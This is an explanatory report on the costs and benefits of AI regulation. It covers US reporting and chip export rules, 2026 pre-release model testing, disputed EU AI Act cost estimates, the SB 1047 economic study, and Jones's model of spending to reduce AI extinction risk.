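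It also gave no cost in dollars. It planned to run the survey under an existing approval for studies of defence-related industries, and wrote that the extra hours did not require a change to that approval's cost estimate. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. The Future Society had estimated that the investment in a model at the 10^26 threshold was about €2 billion, so the paperwork would have cost each company roughly 0.003% of that.

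Paperwork burden estimates exclude the cost of anything companies do because of what their reports reveal. If a report led a developer to delay a dangerous model by three months, the estimate would include the hours spent writing the report but not the cost of the delay.

The paperwork burden of a rule that only requires information is probably close to its full compliance cost. The main exception here is the risk of a leak. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A thief who learned how a company protects its weights could do far more than $1 million of damage, including some of the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

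The bureau labelled the proposal a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, but the published text contains no dollar estimate of costs or benefits. It also skipped the usual analysis of a rule's effects on small businesses, because it expected only large technology companies to have enough computing power to be covered. That seems right, since a small firm could not have afforded a 10^26-operation training run in 2024.

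### Benefits to national defence

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence, so it described the benefits mostly in terms of defence. Officials could use the reports to check whether weapons makers had access to good models, and whether those models were reliable enough for military use and could withstand cyberattacks.

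The Bureau of Industry and Security raised catastrophic harm last in this argument. It wrote that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons, and it wanted the results of any tests on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. In a press release, the bureau called the information "vital" for limiting misuse by foreign adversaries and other groups. It did not put bounds or a value on the catastrophic harm.

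Valuing the reports would have been difficult, because a report can help prevent harm only if someone in government reads it, recognises the danger and acts effectively. The bureau mentioned investing in the defence industry, counteracting dangerous capabilities and checking safeguards against theft, but it did not explain what test result would lead to which action, or what it could do if a company refused to hold back a dangerous model. Without some account of this, even a good estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be enough to work out the reports' value.

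The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished that November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This also revoked the order's instruction to collect the reports.

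### Chips for allies, limits for most others

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, went much further than asking for information. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and then made exceptions. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had published them. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries:

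- **Allies.** The rule exempted 18 countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, from its limits.
- **Most other countries.** About 120 countries faced a cap on the chips they could import.
- **Adversaries.** China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

The bureau measured the caps in total processing performance, a unit that combines the number of chips with their speed. For most capped countries, the allowance through 2027 equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a standard chip for training AI.

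Customers could get around the caps with small orders. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) included an exception that let a customer receive up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies could also apply to become "validated end users" by meeting security requirements for their data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says these companies would get their own allowances, which would not count against the country's.

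Even for a sale to an ally, the buyer had to certify once that it would follow the conditions, and the seller had to send a written notice with each shipment. For very large buyers, the seller also had to email the certificate to the bureau. These tasks count towards a paperwork burden, as does filling in a licence application, but the refusal of a licence does not.

Suppose a company in a capped country orders 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each. If the seller spends 20 hours on the licence application at $100 an hour, the paperwork burden is $2,000. If the bureau refuses the licence because the country has used up its allowance, the seller loses a $300 million order, but the paperwork burden is still $2,000. A few thousand such orders would create a paperwork burden of a few million dollars, while the refused sales could be worth hundreds of billions.

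Lost revenue overstates the cost to society. A seller that loses an order avoids the cost of making the chips or, when chips are scarce, can sell them to someone else. If another customer would pay the same price, the seller loses almost nothing, although the company that was refused may lose a great deal. A proper impact assessment would have needed a forecast of worldwide demand for chips, including how many orders the caps would stop.

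### Companies' own figures

Before the bureau published the rule, Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. Oracle rents out computing power from data centres around the world, so it had a strong interest in stopping the rule. His figure is hard to believe as a share of sales, because Nvidia, by far the largest seller, billed nearly half of its revenue that year to customers in the United States, who needed no export licence.

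The cost of a narrower restriction is better documented. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, plus $2.5 billion of sales that it could not make that quarter. The company has campaigned against export controls, but it gave these figures in its financial results, where misleading investors would be illegal. The figures do not show what the diffusion rule would have cost, because that rule would have affected many more countries but let most of them keep buying.

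### Which duties of analysis applied

Export controls are exempt from several of the procedures that normally force an agency to explain a rule's effects.

| Duty | Did it apply to the diffusion rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invite public comment before the rule takes effect | No | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls |
| Analyse effects on small businesses | No | The duty generally covers only rules that need public comment first |
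| Assess large costs to the private sector under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act | No | The act excludes rules necessary for national security |
| Assess costs and benefits under Executive Order 12866 | Yes | The order exempts military and foreign-affairs rules, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods |
| Estimate the paperwork burden | Yes | The Paperwork Reduction Act has no general exemption for export controls |

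The bureau invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. The deadline for comments was 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Companies therefore had four months to prepare, and the bureau could still have changed the rule, but nobody outside government could challenge an estimate of its effects in advance.

The broadest duty, to weigh costs against benefits, therefore still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) record marks the rule as significant, but the docket lists no supporting documents such as a separate economic analysis. The government's regulatory agenda later listed the plan to rescind the rule as "Other Significant" rather than "Economically Significant", the higher category for rules with effects of $100 million a year or more. It is hard to see how repealing worldwide limits on AI chips could have a smaller effect,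 since 3,400 H100s at $30,000 each cost more than $100 million.

The bureau described the dangers qualitatively but in some detail. It cited US intelligence agencies' assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps someone design a weapon and solve problems in making it. The bureau also described, again qualitatively, benefits of AI for healthcare, education and work on climate change that the rule might delay in countries facing a cap.

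Valuing the security benefit would have required estimating both how dangerous AI is and how refused buyers would respond, because the rule changed where companies could put chips. If those buyers settled for fewer chips or met the security requirements, fewer dangerous models might have ended up in poorly protected data centres. But if they bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would have lost the sale and any control over security. The rule could therefore have raised catastrophic risk in some countries while lowering it in others.

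MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, discusses how the framework might affect a coordinated pause in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). An export system that records where large numbers of chips go could help governments check whether others were keeping to a pause. This benefit could be very large, but it depends on governments first agreeing to a pause, which makes it even harder to estimate than the chance of misuse.

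### A car rule with a price

Agencies can estimate the costs of security rules. On 16 January 2025, one day after the diffusion rule, the same bureau published a rule restricting internet-connected vehicle technology from companies linked to foreign adversaries. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), the bureau estimated that the rule would cost $160 million to $250 million a year. It had asked for comments twice before finishing the rule and analysed the effects on small businesses.

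The bureau told GAO that the rule's benefits included "reduced chances of catastrophic attack" through stolen data or remote manipulation of cars. GAO's summary gives no dollar value for this benefit. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the rule would break even by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.16 to 0.25 percentage points. Because the bureau estimated the rule's costs, a reader could work out this threshold and ask whether the chance of an attack was ever that high.

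The costs of a car rule are easier to estimate than those of a cap on chips, because analysts know roughly how many cars people buy and which suppliers carmakers would have to replace. Demand for AI chips was growing so fast that any forecast for 2027 might have been badly wrong. But the bureau had to make some assumptions about future demand to set the caps, and it could have published a range of costs based on them.

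### Repeal without a repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and had told officials not to enforce it. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) quotes the department as calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department gave its reasons in a press release, but did not estimate how much companies would gain or how much protection the country would lose.

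The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement, and the department told GAO that it had only started the process of removing it. GAO concluded that the decision to stop enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies still had to decide how much risk to take, since the original rule was legally in force. If some companies followed it anyway, they bore costs that the government had said it did not want to impose.

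In June 2025 a bureau official said that the security concerns remained and that colleagues were discussing what should fill the "void", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review in February 2026. The government's agenda described the plan as rescinding parts of the diffusion framework and replacing them with something more streamlined. It is unclear whether the bureau has since published the rule or whether it wrote a cost-benefit analysis for that review.

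### Voluntary access and compulsory withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software vulnerabilities.

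The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one this way, because the order cites no law that would authorise it. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used its existing power to impose export controls and barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls this action "chaotic". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market. They returned on 1 July.

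RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

Think tanks with quite different politics concluded that the system was mandatory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours technology and markets, says the order created an involuntary preapproval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and reports that the administration finished it in early August but declined to publish it.

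The administration does not appear to have published a cost or benefit analysis of any of these measures, and it may not have been required to. Executive Order 12866 covers general rules made by agencies, so it does not apply to the president's own orders or to a directive aimed at one company. A voluntary framework imposes no formal requirement that an agency would have to justify. The duty to estimate paperwork burdens may not apply either, because it covers only requests for information from ten or more respondents, and few companies develop frontier models.

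The costs could still be much larger than those of the 2024 reporting proposal. If a model cost €2 billion to develop and investors want a return of 10% a year, a 30-day delay costs about €16 million, before counting lost sales. The 90 days in the draft order would have cost about €49 million. Developers could avoid most of this cost by letting the government test the model while they finish their own tests. A sudden withdrawal is worse than a delay, because customers may already have built products that depend on the model.

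RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, but gives no figure. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* points to a less obvious burden, the uncertainty companies face when the government intervenes case by case without clear rules. A developer that cannot predict whether it will be allowed to sell a model may invest less in it, or spend more on safety tests in the hope of avoiding intervention. An analysis would have to count the lower investment as a cost and at least part of the extra testing as a benefit.

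The benefits should in one respect be easier to estimate than those of the earlier rules. In 2024 the bureau had to consider models that nobody had built yet, but in June 2026 officials were deciding about particular models, which they or the developers could test for the ability to find software flaws or help with weapons. Officials could have compared the expected damage from releasing a model at once with the damage from releasing it a month later, after operators had time to repair the flaws it could find. They may have done so in private, with evidence they had good reason to keep secret, but they could have published the expected cost of the delay without revealing that evidence.

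## Cost figures from trade groups and think tanks

Trade groups and think tanks often publish their own estimates of what an AI rule will cost when the government has published none, or one that critics distrust. They usually do so during negotiations or shortly before a vote, because they want to influence the result, and no official watchdog checks their work. Their figures may still be right, but the motive and the lack of official review are reasons to redo the arithmetic.

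A US think tank estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. A consultancy predicted that California's SB 1047 would close or drive out much of the state's AI industry. Groups that want stricter rules also choose how to present their numbers. The Future Society, for example, gave its low estimate of compliance costs as a percentage of very large investments.

### The €31 billion estimate

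The European figure comes from Benjamin Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Tech Monitor describes ITIF as pro-industry. According to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021), ITIF's board included policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The article is openly hostile, and board membership does not show who paid for the estimate.

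In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He started from the study that Renda and colleagues had written for the Commission. They had calculated that meeting all five main requirements would cost €29,277 for an average system, or 17.2% of its €170,000 price. They had also forecast how much the EU would invest in AI. Multiplying the two reproduces Mueller's total:

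| Year | EU investment in AI (€ billion) | 17.2% of that (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.5 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 22.2 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 32.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 66.3 | 11.4 |
| **Total** | **182.0** | **31.3** |

Renda and colleagues published the right-hand column as an intermediate step. It shows what the Act would cost if it treated every AI system as high-risk and no developer already did any of the work it requires.

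Mueller also wrote that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Tech Monitor gives the lost investment as €10.9 billion, the same as the yearly compliance cost, so he seems to have assumed that each euro spent on compliance reduces AI investment by a euro. Adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

The Center omitted the harms that the Act was meant to prevent. ITIF lists several costs that the Center thought real but could not quantify, such as lost investment in start-ups and a brain drain, but it lists no unquantified benefits.

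The five years have passed without the high-risk rules applying. The final Act set their start for August 2026 at the earliest, and the EU has since postponed them further. Companies spent something on preparing, but the law did not require them to spend close to €31 billion by 2025. The late start is little evidence of whether 17.2% is the right rate once the rules apply.

### Which assumption moves the total

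The think tank CEPS had led the study for the Commission and defended it that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which identifies two main errors in the €31 billion estimate. Mueller had applied the 17% rate to all AI spending, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. He had also ignored the business-as-usual share.

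The table below shows the five-year total, in billions of euros, recalculated for different shares of high-risk systems. The last column uses the lower of the study's two market forecasts.

| High-risk share | Full 17.2% rate | After business as usual | After business as usual, smaller market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 7.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
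| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 | 10.4 |

The high-risk share affects the cost estimate most. Lowering it from 100% to 10% removes nine tenths of the cost, while the business-as-usual deduction removes less than a quarter. That deduction is also weakly supported. Renda and colleagues ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they use data, assumed that IT, the most data-intensive, would save half the cost, and assumed that the others would catch up over time.

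Mueller defended his figure by telling Tech Monitor that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But a 35% share gives a cost of €11 billion, about a third of his headline figure. These sectors' share of the economy is also a poor guide to the share of AI systems that are high-risk, because the Act covers particular uses within a sector. CEPS points out that AI in education is high-risk only if it assesses students or helps decide who gets a place.

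Some of the study's other assumptions understate the cost. Renda and colleagues priced labour at €32 an hour, which most experts at their own workshop thought was too low for AI specialists. Most of the €29,277 is staff time, so doubling the wage would raise the rate from 17% to about 31%. The cost per system also includes €12,800 a year for staff, which the study counts only once, although a system may be used for years. Counting it every year would add about €1.8 billion to the five-year total at a 10% share. Outside assessments would add more, and with these included, the study's own estimates for 2021 to 2025 total €4.4 billion.

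With a 25% share, no business-as-usual deduction, doubled wages and yearly staff costs, the total is about €23 billion before adding the cost of outside assessments. A figure near €31 billion is therefore conceivable as a worst case. But Mueller presented it as a realistic estimate and reached it by applying the high-risk rate to systems that were not high-risk.

*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, examines the costs to individual organisations and leaves the effect on the whole economy for later. Haataja runs a company that sells AI governance software, and Bryson is an academic at the Hertie School in Berlin. They warn readers not to confuse the Commission's impact assessment with the study behind it, because the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories. They write that the Center apparently missed this.

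The Commission's estimate also looks low compared with the study's. If 10% of AI systems are subject to the requirements, the study puts compliance costs in 2025 at up to €726 million, after subtracting what companies would spend anyway. The Commission's range stopped at €500 million, even though it allowed for shares of up to 15%. The Commission counted only three of the five requirements, while Mueller used the study's highest figures.

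The Commission repeated to Tech Monitor that robustness and accuracy were business as usual. Mueller answered that if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both arguments make sense if most developers are careful and a few are not. The law would then cost careful developers little and careless ones a lot, and nearly all of its safety benefit would come from its effect on the careless ones. An estimate based on an average firm cannot show that the costs and benefits are concentrated in those few firms.

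### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission had little evidence for its estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and several later studies found higher shares. Most of these studies came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business and has campaigned for a narrower high-risk category.

*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 start-ups in six countries, with help from national AI associations. About a third classified their main product as high-risk, and Liebl and Klein thought the true share might be as high as half. The British government used the survey to test its own estimate. The start-ups classified themselves, a third had not looked into the Act before the survey, and Liebl and Klein did not check how well the rest understood it.

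The survey also gives inconsistent figures for companies considering moving out of the EU or stopping work on AI, with 16% in the summary and around 12% in the main text. In the main text, 16% is the share that expected the Act to *help* their business, so the summary may use that number by mistake.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) looked at more than 100 AI systems used in companies and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. Most of the others were too unclear to classify. The 18% may now be too high, because the final Act exempts some systems in listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 work did not take this exemption into account.

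The largest study is appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which Bavaria's digital ministry funded. Researchers classified 628 German start-ups themselves, with help from a language model and manual checks. They reached a conclusion for 559 and classified 142 of those (25.4%) as high-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of the other 69 were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

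However, the researchers classified each start-up by its highest-risk use, so a company with one high-risk product out of five counts as high-risk. Start-ups may also differ from the large firms that account for much of Europe's AI spending. The high-risk share of systems could still be below 15%, but the Commission's range now looks more optimistic than cautious. At a 25% share, the study's method gives a five-year cost of €6 billion to €8 billion.

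Nobody can measure the true share of AI systems that are high-risk until the criteria for that category are settled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in the summer of 2026, with a consultation open until 23 July.

### The €400,000 quality system

Mueller's second well-known estimate was that a smaller firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. Most of this is for a quality management system, which the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have. It is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, and auditors check these procedures.

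Renda and colleagues took the underlying numbers from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a medical-device company with 100 employees. Six of the eleven people who answered a questionnaire at their workshop considered his estimates the most realistic. For a company without a quality system, setting one up and getting one product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year. The upper estimate plus one year of upkeep comes to €401,450.

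For smaller companies, the researchers split the cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100).

The fixed part is about €167,000 to €236,000, and the variable part €97,000 to €166,000. A company with 50 employees would therefore pay €216,000 to €319,000, and one with ten employees about €177,000 to €252,000. Mueller applied the figure for 100 employees to a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. He assumed a profit of €1 million, so a €400,000 bill would take 40% of it in the first year, and upkeep would take about 7% in later years.

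The Commission did not include the cost of quality systems in its total. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* quotes Commission staff as saying that including it would be "misleading", since most companies making AI systems already have a quality system. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, answered that this might be true of established manufacturers, but that new companies would have to set one up.

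Renda and colleagues also expected small firms to be less likely to have a quality system, and the cost of building them could be large. At Cobbaert's prices, 1,000 companies would spend €193 million to €330 million, plus upkeep. For 10,000 companies, the one-off cost would about equal five years of the other requirements at a 10% share. Mueller is quoted as saying that his estimate took quality systems into account, but this can only be true of the €400,000 figure, because the other costs alone add up to the €31 billion.

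Barczentewicz and Mueller also argued that the draft's definition of AI covered ordinary software. Their example was a school that uses a spreadsheet to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Negotiators later narrowed the definition, so that example is now much weaker.

The best argument from trade groups and think tanks concerns products that companies decide not to build because of regulation. If the AI Act persuaded every company to avoid high-risk uses, compliance costs would be zero, but society might lose a great deal. Liebl and Klein interviewed a founder whose company was developing a system to warn hospital staff when an intensive-care patient's brain pressure was about to rise. Certification under existing medical-device law would already cost €300,000 to €400,000 and mean waiting about a year. Because of the AI Act, the founder was considering giving up medical work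 for music.

If that system would have saved ten lives, valued at €3.5 million each, abandoning it would cost €35 million, far more than any compliance cost. But a faulty version could miss the patients who most need help, which is why the Act regulates such products. Barczentewicz and Mueller ask which "specific ills" the Act is supposed to prevent, but they do not estimate the value of preventing them or the value of the products that might be lost.

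### How the figures spread

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, used the Center's arguments to ask for a new impact assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he repeats the 35% share and writes that a quality system costs "at least €400,000", whereas the Center had written "up to" that amount. He also describes €10 million as the turnover of the average small or medium-sized firm, although such firms add only about €174,000 of value a year on average.

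Industry groups used the numbers again in March 2026, while the EU was negotiating the delay to the high-risk rules. The *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), from the technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE and its allies, warned that a small or medium-sized firm could face €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The first figure is the study's upper estimate for a company with 50 employees and no quality system. The second is about twice the study's €71,400 estimate for upkeep.

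*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by DIGITALEUROPE's director general, repeats the old €31bn total in its headline but does not explain it. She raises the upper limit for initial costs to €600,000, citing a study by the German AI Association, but half of that sum is a yearly operating cost, according to her footnote. The source appears to be an interview study of 23 leading AI providers, described in *Making digital regulation work*. The providers included the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral, neither of which is a typical small firm.

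DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues gave the same figure for 2025 at a 10% share, but for the whole world; their EU figure was €726 million. Bonefeld-Dahl cites one of DIGITALEUROPE's own briefings, so the match may be a coincidence.

Unlike the Center, Bonefeld-Dahl discusses harm, writing that there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. This is a fair challenge to a law that would cost billions. But the rules she wanted to postpone include the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, so the delay also means authorities will collect less of the evidence she asks for.

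In one of her examples, a manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from animals, because animals kept triggering the safety barriers and stopping production at night. The manufacturer abandoned the camera after looking at the Act's requirements. The lost production is a cost, but a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running.

### The study of SB 1047

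Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* is dated 12 August 2024, about two weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1047. It concludes that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, publicised this conclusion in CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Neither document identifies who paid for the study.

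To measure what California might lose, the consultants reported that start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, over half of the world's funding for AI start-ups. They also reported that an official industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic had 111,259 employees in California that year, who earned $215,968 on average and paid an estimated $1.86 billion in state income tax.

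That category covers most research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of those employees may have nothing to do with AI. It contains 3,496 workplaces, but SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only a handful of companies could afford. The study also lists the $17.6 billion that California collected in capital gains tax from all sources. It describes the rise from $7.6 billion ten years earlier as 32%, but the correct figure is 132%. CalChamber Alert repeated the mistake.

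The prediction that companies would close or leave does not follow from any of these figures. Encina Advisors argue that the bill would create uncertainty because developers might not know which expenses counted towards the $100 million, a concern taken from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. Developers might also be unable to affirm that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, since researchers had shown that attackers could get around the safeguards of leading chatbots.

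Both concerns were reasonable, but the study does not estimate how many companies would leave, which would require comparing the cost of complying with the cost of moving. The consultants wrote that the potential loss was difficult to quantify, and they did not estimate it. "Substantial portions" could mean almost any loss between 1% and half of the $1.86 billion in income tax. Losing 1% would cost California about $19 million a year, roughly what the legislature's analysts expected the bill to cost the budget, while losing half would cost $930 million a year.

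Encina Advisors mentions critical harm only as something developers might be unable to rule out, and treats this purely as a problem for companies. But if attackers can bypass a model's safeguards, that is also evidence of the danger the bill was meant to reduce.

The bill's supporters offered no more evidence for their claims about cost than its critics did. The Assembly's privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded to warnings about relocation by pointing out that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Anthropic wrote to the governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. None of them gave a figure for compliance costs or for the harm prevented.

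Wiener does at least address why a company would move. If the law still applies to a developer that moves to Texas, the move saves nothing unless the developer also gives up its Californian customers. His argument is weaker for founders deciding where to start a company, who may avoid a state they think is hostile even if the law would affect them equally elsewhere.

### What SB 53 can and cannot test

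Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can check what it would have done. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, has been in force since January 2026. It is unclear how much developers have spent complying with it or whether any company has left California because of it.

The frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish are of limited help in estimating the law's added cost. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, which fits its earlier statement that it already did most of what the bill required. But a framework describes what a developer promises to do, not how many hours it spends or how much of the work is new. Researchers would need records from before and after the law, which only the developers have.

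Counting companies that leave the state would be easier, but it could mislead. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a California law on schools and transgender pupils. The next month he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. Someone counting departing technology companies that summer could have wrongly attributed these moves to the AI bill.

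Even good evidence about SB 53 would be a weak test of the predictions for SB 1047. SB 1047 had much higher fines, and it would have made developers test their models, hold back dangerous ones and pay for yearly audits, none of which SB 53 requires. If every developer stays in California under SB 53, Encina Advisors could still have been right about SB 1047. Departures would be more informative, because a company that leaves over SB 53 would probably have left over SB 1047 too.

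## Putting a money value on lower catastrophic risk

None of the assessments described so far put a money value on lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe, and neither did the trade groups and think tanks that disputed them. A few economists and philosophers have tried, by combining a probability of catastrophe with the value of a statistical life, which governments already use for road safety and pollution. Their estimates range from zero to more than a quarter of national income.

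### Jones's model

US agencies spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies that by a 1% chance of dying and gets $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Because the money would protect the rest of someone's life, they could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year.

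That is what removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model. One person stands for society and divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the wellbeing from the rest of life if extinction does not happen, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much wellbeing today as it adds in expected future life. This gives

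s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

For exact answers Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending:

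δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Spending can remove only a share φ of the initial risk δ₀, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. Jones sets α by asking what share of this removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on reducing it.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
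| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Future generations count for nothing in the baseline. Nobody has measured the second and third rows, and Jones chose wide ranges for them.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
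| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

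The numbers did not change between the January 2025 draft and the March version, but the claims became more modest. In January Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most scenarios, and in March he wrote that it "can be justified" and added the figures for remaining risk. The abstract of the published chapter puts the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's recommendation as at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

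### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The size of these results seems to come from a mistake about time. In the baseline, people give up 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk by as much as ten years of spending can. But the model compares the lost consumption with the value of life as if the loss lasted only one year.

According to slides Jones presented in August 2025, spending a full year's GDP lowers the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk the most, but even they return only about 40 cents each in benefits.

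Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The model's result for a 1% risk would then match its current result for a 0.1% risk, which Jones says is to spend nothing. Of the eleven variations he reports, only the one with a future generation would still justify any spending, at about 5% of GDP. By a rough calculation, optimal spending would be zero in five out of six of his main simulations.

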